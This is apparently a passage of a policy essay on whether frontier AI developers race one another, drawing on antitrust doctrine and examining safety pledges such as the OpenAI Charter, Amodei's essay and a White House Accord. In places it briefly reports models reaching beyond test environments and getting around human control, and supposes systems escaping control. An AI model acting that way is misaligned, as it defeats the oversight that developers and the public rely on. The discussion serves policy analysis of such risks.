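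Some features of this episode are close to ideal for testing whether one developer is reacting to another. The dates are exact, and Anthropic did not choose them. The restrictions were prompted by concern about cybersecurity, as ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported, not by a competitor's launch schedule. If other developers had been rushing because of Anthropic's new models, the restrictions gave them less reason to.

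But the government also restricted other developers. Hürriyet Daily News' *US gov't lifts restrictions on powerful AI models, Anthropic says* reported that over the same couple of weeks the administration had limited major US technology companies' ability to release advanced models. During that period, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a limited launch at the government's request. If OpenAI was more cautious that month, the cause may have been the government's restrictions rather than the absence of Fable 5.

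The suspension was also short. In the worked example above, with a brake of 0.5 a year, a country whose rival drops to zero eventually falls from 5 to 2, but it takes about 17 months to get halfway and is still at about 4.93 after 18 days. A developer could react faster by moving a launch date, which can take an afternoon, but it can't usefully redesign a training run or rebuild a testing program in less than three weeks. Anthropic also didn't drop to zero. It kept its older models, and its rivals could expect the two new ones to return.

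A racing competitor might have spent longer on testing because the threat had receded, or it might have hurried to win Anthropic's stranded customers before the models came back. An observer who had not chosen between these predictions beforehand could describe either response as evidence of a race. A test for a reaction alone could count either response, but it would require knowing the competitor's plans as of 11 June.

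### Reactions that come early

Developers respond to what they expect, often before anything is public. An observer who looks for changes only from the announcement onward can therefore miss the whole reaction. Suppose A announces a delay on 1 June, but B heard about it on 10 May and extended its planned tests from four weeks to eight on 15 May. Someone comparing B's plans in the last two weeks of May with those in June would find eight weeks in both and wrongly conclude that B had ignored the news.

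The period examined should start when the rival learned of the change, or could first have learned of it. OpenAI's push on the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, began with rumors rather than an announcement. Outsiders seldom know when a rumor reached a company, but they can look further back before the announcement to check whether the rival had already begun to change.

A company can also react to something it expects but that never happens. It might cut its tests short to beat a competitor's launch that had been quietly cancelled. The public record would then show that the company hurried, but would contain no launch to explain why. Smith notes that expectations also complicate the estimates for countries, whose budgets and weapons programs are usually easier to see than an AI company's plans.

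### How much a few events can prove

The release-date test keeps false alarms rare, but as a result it misses most real reactions. Suppose that B deliberately times one launch in four to follow A's within three days and schedules the rest at random. Counting both deliberate and accidental matches, each of B's launches has a 29% chance of falling within three days after one of A's. The chance that three or more of six launches do so is only about 23%, so in most years the test would miss B's reactions.

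More years of data make a reaction easier to detect. With 18 launches each over three years, an equally strict test would require five matches and would detect the same behavior about 62% of the time. But this assumes that B behaved the same way throughout. In three years a frontier developer may change its chief executive, its main product and the rival it worries about most, in which case the average would not describe its behavior in any actual period.

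Natural experiments, in which one developer stops for reasons outside its control, are even rarer. An observer might find two or three a year, and each has its own complications, as June's did. Pooling them would mean treating a government order, a fire and a failed training run as the same kind of event. Even the experiment with paid volunteers, who played under fixed rules, could not separate copying from a shared willingness to take risks.

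An observer who tests a handful of launches and finds no pattern usually has too little data to tell whether one developer is reacting to another. A single internal message that gives a rival's launch as the reason for cutting a test can be stronger evidence than the statistics. It establishes that the company reacted on one occasion, though it can't show how often the company does so.

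## What antitrust law infers from parallel conduct

Judges in antitrust cases, like observers of AI companies, often have to decide why several firms did the same thing at about the same time without a document that explains it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. A firm that raises its price on its own normally breaks no law, but executives who agree with a competitor to raise prices may go to prison. Liability therefore depends largely on whether parallel conduct, meaning similar behavior by several firms, came from an agreement, from the firms' reactions to each other, or from a shared cause.

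### Two disputes about movie theaters

In July 1934 the manager of Interstate Circuit, which ran nearly every first-run movie theater in six Texas cities, wrote to eight film distributors. He told them that if they wanted their films in his best theaters, they had to stop other theaters from showing those films later for less than 25 cents or as part of a double feature. Most independent theaters there charged 15 cents or less. Each letter listed all eight distributors as addressees, so every distributor knew the others had received the same demand.

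All eight distributors accepted the terms in four of the six cities, according to Applied Antitrust's *The Seminal Conspiracy Cases*, and the trial court cited no evidence that they had talked to one another. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless found a conspiracy in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939). A distributor that accepted alone risked losing the independent theaters' business, but all eight could expect higher profits if everyone accepted. The majority wrote that it "taxes credulity" to think they all made such a large change without some understanding. The Court held it was enough that each distributor knew joint action was invited and then took part.

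The majority also counted against the distributors their failure to call as a witness any executive who had the authority to decide. The distributors had called local managers to testify that they acted independently.

Fifteen years later the distributors won a similar case, *Theatre Enterprises, Inc. v. Paramount Film Distributing Corp* (1954). The Crest, a new theater about six miles from downtown Baltimore, had asked each of them for first-run films, and all had refused, giving much the same reasons. They said the Crest would compete with the downtown theaters they already supplied, and that its drawing area was less than a tenth of a downtown theater's. A jury believed them, and the U.S. Supreme Court let the verdict stand. The Court held that a jury may infer an agreement from parallel behavior, but that such behavior does not conclusively prove one.

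The Texas distributors suddenly changed how they did business, in a way that was profitable for each only if the others did the same. The Baltimore distributors kept an old policy that each had reason to follow regardless of what the others did. AI developers that all release models in the spring because new chips arrived in the winter resemble the Baltimore distributors. If they all dropped a month of testing they had always done, they would look more like the Texas ones, though they might still be reacting to one another without any shared understanding.

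### Ruling out independent action

Later decisions made agreements harder to prove. In *Matsushita* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese competitors of conspiring to sell at a loss in the United States until they had driven the Americans out. The Supreme Court doubted that sensible firms would accept years of certain losses for a chance at a monopoly. It required evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the firms acted independently. Conduct that fits lawful competition and conspiracy equally well is not enough by itself. In the terms used earlier for signs of racing, such conduct has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it does not change the odds that the firms conspired.

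The justices were also particularly worried that courts might mistakenly punish firms for cutting prices. Firms would then stop cutting them, and customers would pay more.

In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this approach to the start of a lawsuit, before the plaintiffs can demand internal documents. Subscribers claimed that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. But each company had an ordinary reason to stay in its own territory, where it had long had a monopoly. The Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct plus a bare claim of conspiracy is not enough.

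This is hard on plaintiffs, because the best evidence of an agreement is usually inside the companies. Outsiders who study AI developers nearly always lack access to such evidence. They too should be slow to accuse companies based on parallel conduct, but when a court dismisses a case for lack of facts, that doesn't show there was no agreement.

### Firms that only watch each other

*Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law* (Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) describes two hypothetical firms selling an identical product that costs $10 a unit to make. They announce prices publicly and have no other contact. At first, firm B charges $25 while firm A charges $10 and gets every customer. A gradually raises its price to $25. When B cuts its price to $24.50 and captures the whole market, A goes back to $10 for a long time before returning to $25, and B doesn't undercut A again. Both firms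 now earn $15 a unit, the most they could have earned as a cartel.

Two American law professors disagreed in the 1960s about whether such parallel conduct should be illegal. Donald Turner argued in 1962 that it should be legal because each firm is only taking account of what its rivals will do, as any sensible firm must. He also thought no court could write a workable order against it, since the judge would have to tell a firm to set its prices as if it had no rivals. He thought a better remedy was to change the industry's structure, for example by breaking up the largest firms.

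Richard Posner replied in 1969 that the firms have a choice. A firm that holds its price at $25 in effect makes an offer, which its rival accepts by charging the same price. Either firm could stop, and the threat of damages would give it a reason to. Courts have mostly followed Turner. Posner, by then a federal judge, ruled for the mobile phone companies in a 2015 case about the price of text messages and accepted that the Sherman Act doesn't forbid silent coordination.

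Silent coordination may also be rarer than the $25 story suggests, because large buyers play sellers off against each other or threaten to buy abroad. Kovacic and colleagues point out that only two firms, Roche and BASF, made one form of vitamin A in the 1990s, and even they needed an explicit agreement to raise the price to a monopoly level.

Turner's objection applies to racing too. Nobody could sensibly order Google to plan as if OpenAI did not exist. But whatever its rivals do, a developer can obey a rule to test every model for at least 20 days. It would be unreasonable to blame a developer for paying attention to a competitor, but reasonable to blame it for cutting short a test it could have finished.

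### Plus factors and their strength

A plus factor is evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. Courts have mainly looked for:

- conduct that would hurt each firm unless it was part of a common plan
- behavior that makes no sense without an agreement
- regular opportunities for rivals to communicate
- results such as extraordinary profits
- the lack of a believable business reason for something suspicious

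Judges have seldom explained which plus factors count most. Kovacic and colleagues rank them by their likelihood ratio, which they call strength. In one of their illustrations, an industry has a 25% chance of having a cartel before anyone looks at the plus factors. An investigator then finds that several firms have started rewarding their sales staff for keeping prices high instead of for winning customers. If 15% of cartels make this change and only 0.1% of other industries do, the ratio is 150 and the probability of a cartel rises to 98%. Stable market shares appear in about two thirds of cartels but also in a fifth of other industries, so their ratio is only 3.3 and they raise the probability from 25% to 53%.

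A "super plus factor" is one that hardly ever appears without an agreement. If the probability of a cartel starts at 50%, a single factor that is 10 times as likely with an agreement as without one raises it above 90%. Two independent factors that are each 4 times as likely, or four that are each twice as likely, also raise it above 90%. The strength ratings in this table follow Kovacic and colleagues, who class the first seven rows as super plus factors.

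| Evidence | Strength as a sign of agreement | Use in looking for racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms know details of a rival's sales or stocks that it had no reason to reveal** | Very strong | Limited; can show what a developer knew |
| **Rivals make payments or deals with no real business purpose** | Very strong | None |
| **Several firms stop rewarding sales staff for market share and reward high prices** | Very strong | Good model for a sudden change in testing |
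| **Firms cut output while prices and profits are high** | Very strong | Suggests joint restraint, the opposite of racing |
| **Market shares stay stable despite spare capacity and high or rising prices** | Very strong | None |
| **Smaller firms together act like one dominant firm, for example by shutting out a competitor** | Very strong | None |
| **A reliable model of independent conduct can't explain actual prices** | Very strong | Good in principle, but needs a period without racing as a baseline |
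| **Market shares are stable, with nothing else known** | Moderate, depending on the industry | None |
| **Profits are high, with nothing else known** | Weak | None |

The ratings can vary by industry. The machines that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of a cardboard box, run continuously at a single speed, so each firm's share of production hardly changes even without a cartel. No one can calculate the ratios from a list of convicted cartels, because the list contains no innocent industries and omits undetected cartels.

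Judges have also tended to consider each factor alone. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (2021) describes dozens of cases in which courts dismissed one factor after another as too weak by itself, and so never asked how likely the whole combination was.

### Which plus factors apply to AI developers

In court, conduct that is profitable only if rivals do the same may point to an agreement, or it may show only that the firms are watching each other. Many plaintiffs have lost because of this ambiguity, but it matters less to someone trying to identify racing, who wants to know whether rivals affect a developer's conduct at all. For that purpose, the useful version of this plus factor is conduct that would be a bad idea if the developer had no competitors. For example, releasing a model before its safety tests are complete exposes a company to accidents and lawsuits.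 A company that was sure of keeping its customers would have less reason to take that risk, though it might still do so because it needed revenue or thought the remaining tests were pointless.

Sudden changes of practice are useful evidence in judging AI developers, as they are in antitrust law, particularly when several companies make the same change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, for example, criticized four companies for weakening their pledges to pause. Each company may have decided independently that its old pledge was unworkable, but the first company to drop a safety promise attracts most of the criticism, and the next can say it is only following. An observer should compare the dates of the changes and the reasons each company gave. Anthropic's reason is unusually clear, because its competitor clause makes its caution depend on whether it has a lead.

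Communications between rivals are poor evidence of racing. Developers can race without communicating, since one can learn of a rival's launch from a customer or a departing employee and react to it. Developers that do communicate may be cooperating on safety. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) treats that exercise as a model for closer cooperation.

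### Why the verdicts do not carry over

Antitrust law treats rivalry as lawful and joint restraint as suspect. Two developers that each shorten their tests to beat the other to market are competing, which the law encourages, but they could face an antitrust case if they agreed to spend ten weeks on every test. A court could therefore rule that AI companies acted independently even if they were racing. A ruling that they had agreed to slow down would be evidence that they weren't.

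The amount of proof needed also depends on the purpose. Kovacic and colleagues derive the threshold of proof from the harm of each kind of mistake. If *h*₁ is the harm of condemning an innocent firm and *h*₂ the harm of clearing a guilty one, a court should condemn when the probability of guilt is above *h*₁/(*h*₁ + *h*₂). A threshold of 90%, which they think suits criminal trials, implies that a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal.

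An unnecessary audit of an AI company does less harm than a false public accusation. If missing a dangerous race would be four times as bad as an unnecessary audit, a regulator should send an auditor whenever the probability of racing is above 20%. That threshold would be far too low for publicly accusing the company.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports their core allegation that the companies publicly agreed to slow their AI development together. The plaintiffs say the companies largely reached this agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it. They argue that customers get less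 for their subscriptions if AI improves more slowly than it would have under competition.

The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) appeared the day after they filed, when the class was only proposed and the companies had not yet commented. Defendants in such cases usually first ask the judge to dismiss the suit, and *Twombly* would govern that request.

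The plaintiffs can draw on *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei invited his rivals to join a common plan, they all knew about the invitation, and three of them answered favorably on the same day. Slowing down would be a sharp change for companies that had been going as fast as they could, and it would be against each one's interest unless the others slowed too, as the companies themselves say. The plaintiffs don't have to infer that the rivals communicated, because they did so in public.

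The companies can reply that the Texas distributors rewrote their contracts, which goes further than praising a letter. Hassabis said the details needed work, and an executive who likes the direction of a plan hasn't committed his company to delay anything. Each company could also have reached the same view independently, since all of them had seen AI systems get around human control. Much of what the companies wanted was government action, and American courts generally protect firms that jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would limit competition. The plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

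Altman's reply to Amodei could help either side. He wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs may present this as a promise to act together immediately. OpenAI may say he meant safety checks, which it can do alone.

The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies committed to anything. The law can punish an agreement before anyone carries it out, so the plaintiffs don't necessarily have to prove that a model came out late. But they need facts suggesting that the companies bound themselves to something, and the public statements show only that the companies' leaders shared an opinion. To win damages, subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown had made their service worse than it would have been.

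Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among these companies control its safety. This is hard to reconcile with a claim that customers suffer when AI improves too slowly. The two are consistent only if the real objection is to companies, rather than elected governments, setting the pace of AI development.

### Cleaner cars held back by agreement

Car makers have twice faced antitrust cases for agreeing to hold back a technology that would have protected the public. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that reduces air pollution. The companies shared their patents for this equipment royalty-free, which left each with little to gain from inventing something better. They had also allegedly agreed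 to install new devices only on dates they set jointly.

In 1964 the car makers said they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models. California then approved devices made by outside companies, and the car makers managed to fit their own to the 1966 models. This showed that the delay was not purely technical. The car makers settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. It barred them from conspiring to delay pollution controls, but they admitted nothing and no court tested the government's evidence.

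The European Commission had stronger evidence when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in July 2021. Daimler had reported the cartel and escaped a fine, and all three companies admitted their part. The three companies had developed systems that clean diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should go between refills. The Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, but had agreed not to compete by doing so. It told them that some of their other cooperation, such as standardizing the filler neck of the tank, was acceptable.

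In both cases the alleged agreement limited how much care firms took, when competition might have increased it. AI developers could do the same, for example by agreeing that none of them will test a model for longer than the law requires, and they might even call this a common safety standard. An observer should therefore ask whether an agreement sets a minimum testing time, which limits the pressure to race, or a maximum, which protects companies from a more careful rival.

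### Does antitrust law prevent safety coordination?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between AI companies or at least made them possible. He asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought the talks could begin without a waiver. Both may be right, because they may mean different kinds of coordination.

Felstead distinguishes four ways in which developers could pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, drawing on a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett:

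- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- The developers sign a contract to pause whenever any of their models fails. A court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, which judges usually condemn without weighing its benefits.
- Each developer makes a separate agreement with the same outside auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports a failure at any of them. This is still risky, but the auditor's independence and objective tests would give the developers a better argument that a court should weigh the benefits.
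- A law requires them all to pause. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

Even a court that weighed the benefits might not accept safety as one of them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The justices refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. AI developers could try to distinguish their case by arguing that a pause makes a safer product possible, but the decision gives them good reason to doubt that a court would agree.

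Short of granting a waiver, regulators could publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are lawful, as Anthropic urged in a 2024 submission to the US government. This would help because, as Felstead notes, companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if they fear an investigation. But a government promise not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs such as the September subscribers, so full protection would need an act of Congress.

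Antitrust law is therefore a fair excuse for not signing an agreement with other developers on the pace of AI, but not for short tests, unfinished safety reports or a refusal to admit outside evaluators, since a developer can fix any of these alone. One way to check whether a company that blames the law is sincere is to see whether it has asked the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed agreement. A company that has never asked has a weak claim that the law stopped it.

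## Pledges that do not say which actions they forbid

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six companies joined Donald Trump in signing a safety pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, whose president signed the Accord, announced a wide range of products the same day designed to make AI more capable and independent, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The announcement didn't break the Accord, because none of its reported terms limits how fast a company may develop AI.

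The summer's statements also did not say which actions they forbade. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman had talked with the White House about building the tools needed to pace AI, so that the government could use them later if necessary. He also said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' July statement. A company that wants such tools to exist can still go as fast as it likes until someone builds them and decides to use them.

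A developer can sincerely support care, cooperation or a slower pace without promising anything that would interfere with its next launch. An observer therefore has to establish what a developer promised before asking whether it broke that promise.

### Six questions to ask of a pledge

An observer can put the same questions to any pledge:

- Which action does it forbid or require?
- Whom does it bind?
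- From what date or event does it apply?
- Who measures whether the developer has kept it?
- What are the exceptions?
- What happens after a breach?

Suppose a company promises that from 1 January 2027 it will not sell access to a new model until a named auditor has had that model for 20 working days. It allows an exception for urgent security fixes and says it will withdraw any model it releases too early. If the auditor receives a model on 1 March and the company starts selling access to it on 15 March, the company has broken its promise, regardless of its motives.

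Each missing answer gives the company a way to avoid the pledge. If the pledge gave no date, the company could say that it applies only to its next generation of models. If it named no auditor, the company could count the days itself and include time spent on an early version. Even with the pledge as written, the company could avoid it by calling its next model an update.

A pledge can be clear on all six questions and still be worthless. A promise to test every model for 20 minutes is an example. The questions help readers judge only whether an outsider could detect a breach.

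A specific pledge is also better evidence of whether the developer that signs it is racing. If 95% of both racing and restrained developers would sign a general promise to be careful, a signature would not help to tell them apart. Suppose that 70% of restrained developers would sign the 20-day promise, but only 20% of racing ones would, because it would delay their launches. A signature would then raise the probability that a developer is restrained from 50% to 78%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a promise is more popular when keeping it would not delay a launch.

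### Asilomar and the OpenAI Charter

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers and executives to Asilomar, in California, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI. Hassabis and Musk were among those who endorsed them. The principle on race avoidance is a single sentence: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

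A team that refused every invitation to discuss safety would clearly violate this principle, but almost any other team could claim to follow it. The principle doesn't specify the standards, so a team with low standards can easily meet them and say it isn't cutting corners. Suppose one team proposes ten weeks of testing for everyone and another offers four. Both have cooperated to some extent, and nobody has the authority to decide whether four weeks would be cutting corners.

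OpenAI went much further in the Charter it published in April 2018. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

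OpenAI's Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a rival and start assisting it under certain conditions. That would be a definite action and a major sacrifice, but the Charter leaves the conditions open to interpretation. By default, OpenAI would judge whether the rival had the right values, was close to AGI and was ahead. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If OpenAI's managers put the rival's chance at 45% and outside forecasters put it at 60%, the Charter doesn't settle whose estimate counts. OpenAI could also choose a different trigger, since this one is only an example.

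Close competitors can also disagree about who is ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both made this promise, and each thought it was the leader, both could go on competing and believe they were keeping it.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026), a critique of Amodei's plan, described Anthropic as "currently winning that AI race". A reader who agreed might ask whether the Charter obliged OpenAI to start helping Anthropic. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic wasn't close enough to AGI, or wasn't the kind of project it had in mind, and no outsider could prove OpenAI wrong.

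### Amodei's September essay

The central sentence of Amodei's essay is "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." This is plainer than the Asilomar principle, but it does not specify a pace, and "we" could mean Anthropic or the whole industry. Amodei adds that progress "will still seem fast" and that pacing does not mean halting training. He wants companies to take "adequate time to align and safeguard their models" and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. Aligning a model means making it reliably act as its developers intend.

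Suppose that Anthropic's models have been improving by 29 points a year on a capability index, roughly the pace that METR estimated. Without restraint they would improve by 45 points next year, but the company limits the gain to 40. Its models would then be improving more slowly than they could have, but faster than in the past. Amodei's sentence could refer to either comparison. The figure of 45 would probably be the company's own estimate, so outsiders could not easily check it.

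The essay also contains a much more definite promise. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving ongoing, employee-like access to outside assessors, called embedded evaluators. They would be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, and would report incidents and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to do this alone and "now", rather than wait for its rivals. If it gave no evaluators access, anyone could see that it had broken the promise.

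Anthropic deserves credit for giving evaluators access, because it makes the company's other promises easier to check. But that access doesn't slow development, and evaluators can check the company's conduct only against commitments that are precise enough.

Karpf objects that Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He is right that a voluntary promise lacks this force, and Amodei himself wants governments to impose the requirement on other developers. Still, a company could not expel its evaluators without doing so in public, but it could quietly decide that "adequate time" meant two months instead of three.

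Anthropic can't carry out the rest of Amodei's plan alone. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and he wants their governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies could disagree about what "unchecked" means. One might think the limit applies to all progress above a certain speed, while another might think it can go as fast as it likes once evaluators have checked its work.

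### The White House Accord

The Accord's signatories were Trump, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Elon Musk, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

The accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the company's board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems they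 identify.

The pledge is fairly specific about organization. A company with no outside auditor after a year would struggle to claim it had kept its word. Under the pledge, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories' companies, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had already disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, so they knew this would be hard.

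The Accord's reported terms don't stop a company from releasing a model that fails its audit. Suppose an auditor tells the board committee in March that a model's controls don't work. The company fixes some of the problems, releases the model in April and keeps working on the rest. It can say it is complying with the Accord, because it promised to fix the problems but not to delay the release until they were fixed. It is also unclear how much the Accord requires of Nvidia, whose main business is selling chips to the other signatories.

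Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He told reporters that about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement. But the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. Embarrassment can hurt a company, but critics can cause it much more easily when everyone agrees that the company broke the Accord.

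The table applies the six questions to the central wording of each pledge.

| Pledge | Action | Who is bound | From when | Who judges | Exceptions | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asilomar principle (2017)** | Cooperate to avoid cutting corners | AI teams in general | No date | Nobody named | None | Nothing specified |
| **OpenAI Charter (2018)** | Stop competing with a rival and help it | OpenAI | When a suitable rival nears AGI first | OpenAI, by default | Rivals with the wrong values or too little concern for safety | Nothing specified |
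| **Amodei's call to slow down (2026)** | Improve capabilities more slowly | "We" | No date | Outside evaluators, on whether safety work had enough time | Training and technical progress continue | Nothing specified |
| **Amodei's promise on evaluators (2026)** | Give outsiders employee-like access | Anthropic | Immediately | Evaluators can report what they find | None in the promise itself | Public embarrassment |
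| **White House Accord (2026)** | Set up controls, audits and board oversight | Companies that train and deploy frontier models | No reported date | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | None reported | Moral pressure, no new legal penalty |

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. Some people who followed AI safety closely thought this broke a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. They believed Anthropic had made that promise because of private conversations or secondhand accounts of the company's plans. Defenders of Anthropic replied that it had never publicly made such a promise.

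Anthropic's published statements were closer to a description of its attitude than to a pledge. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explained that the company generally didn't publish its capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up AI progress. Anthropic had also trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude later, when the gap between Claude and the best public models was smaller. Anthropic hadn't promised to hold back a model again, though a reader could easily conclude that it meant to stay behind the frontier.

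The promise that people remembered could have meant several things:

- **Never release a model better than every rival's.** Claude 3 Opus broke this, if Anthropic's benchmark results are a fair measure.
- **Never release a model that is much better.** This is arguable, since GPT-4 was a year old and some of the margins were small.
- **Never speed up the field as a whole.** To judge this, an observer would have to know whether rivals went faster because of Claude 3 Opus.

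Both sides could therefore have remembered the same conversation accurately. An executive can truthfully say "We don't want to push the frontier" while being willing to do it if competitors leave no attractive alternative. Someone deciding whether to invest in the company or work there may take this as a rule against doing so. If the executive knew the listener would take it that way, the listener can fairly complain of being misled, but that is harder to prove than a broken rule.

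Anthropic could have avoided the dispute by stating in writing either that it would not release a model that beat the best public one by more than a set margin on named tests, or that it reserved the right to lead. Either statement would have disappointed someone at the time, which may be one reason companies leave such things unwritten.

### Competitor clauses

Written policies can be clearer about how rivals affect a developer's promises. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework and at least one other include a clause about competitors.

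Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

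Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is looser. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones, since one company's precautions do little for society if others take none.

Anthropic's 2024 policy had a clause much like OpenAI's. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act. In the 2026 revision, Anthropic promises a delay only while it believes it has a "significant lead". According to Axios, the revision narrowed the conditions under which Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model.

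Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 on some scale, and a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI's clause would let it go down to just above 4 if it met the other conditions. Even if the rival had the same clause, it couldn't cite OpenAI's cut as a reason to go below 4, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stronger. The clause therefore lets developers lower their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one, but not below it.

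If every developer had Google's clause, each could wait for the others to adopt the protocols. They could all adopt them or all decline to, and either outcome would comply with everyone's policy. As in the assurance game, the result would depend on what each developer expected the others to do.

If three developers have all adopted Anthropic's condition and are within a month of one another, none has a significant lead, so none has to delay. The promise therefore applies when a developer is far ahead and can most easily wait, but not when the race is closest. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly, taking fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

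Competitor clauses have a reasonable defense when a rival has already created the same danger, but not when each developer adds to the danger. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a dangerous weapon, a company that withholds the same information may lose customers without protecting anybody. But suppose that each carelessly built system has an independent 2% chance of escaping human control and causing a catastrophe in a given year. Four such systems carry a total risk of about 7.8%, and a fifth raises it to 9.6%. The fifth developer adds almost as much risk as the first did, so it can't excuse itself by saying that the danger already exists.

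The clauses at least make clear that a developer may react to its rivals, but they also let a developer that lowers its safeguards blame another. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, rejects this excuse. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he told Axios. He argues that AI companies stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law would have bound the rivals whose conduct the clauses address. Amodei writes that Anthropic has advocated well-considered regulation, so the charge may fit some companies better than others.

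Anthropic has also kept to a commitment even though a rival was ready to take its place. Around the time it revised its policy, it refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement allowed a broad range of military uses. The government still found another supplier, but Anthropic had named the uses it ruled out, and outsiders could see what the company gave up.

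### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, and standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that the two differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires before people act, while a court works out what a standard required after they have acted. A rule therefore takes more work to make than a standard, but less work each time someone applies it.

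Suppose a detailed rule on safety testing costs $2 million to design and $50,000 to apply to each launch. A standard of "adequate testing" costs $200,000 to write, but having experts judge each launch against it costs $250,000. The rule costs $1.8 million more at the start but saves $200,000 per launch, so it recoups the extra cost after nine launches. Six developers that each released six models a year would reach nine launches in three months.

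Frequent launches therefore strengthen the case for rules, provided the rules last. If new training methods forced regulators to redesign this rule every two months, its benefits would never justify the effort of designing it.

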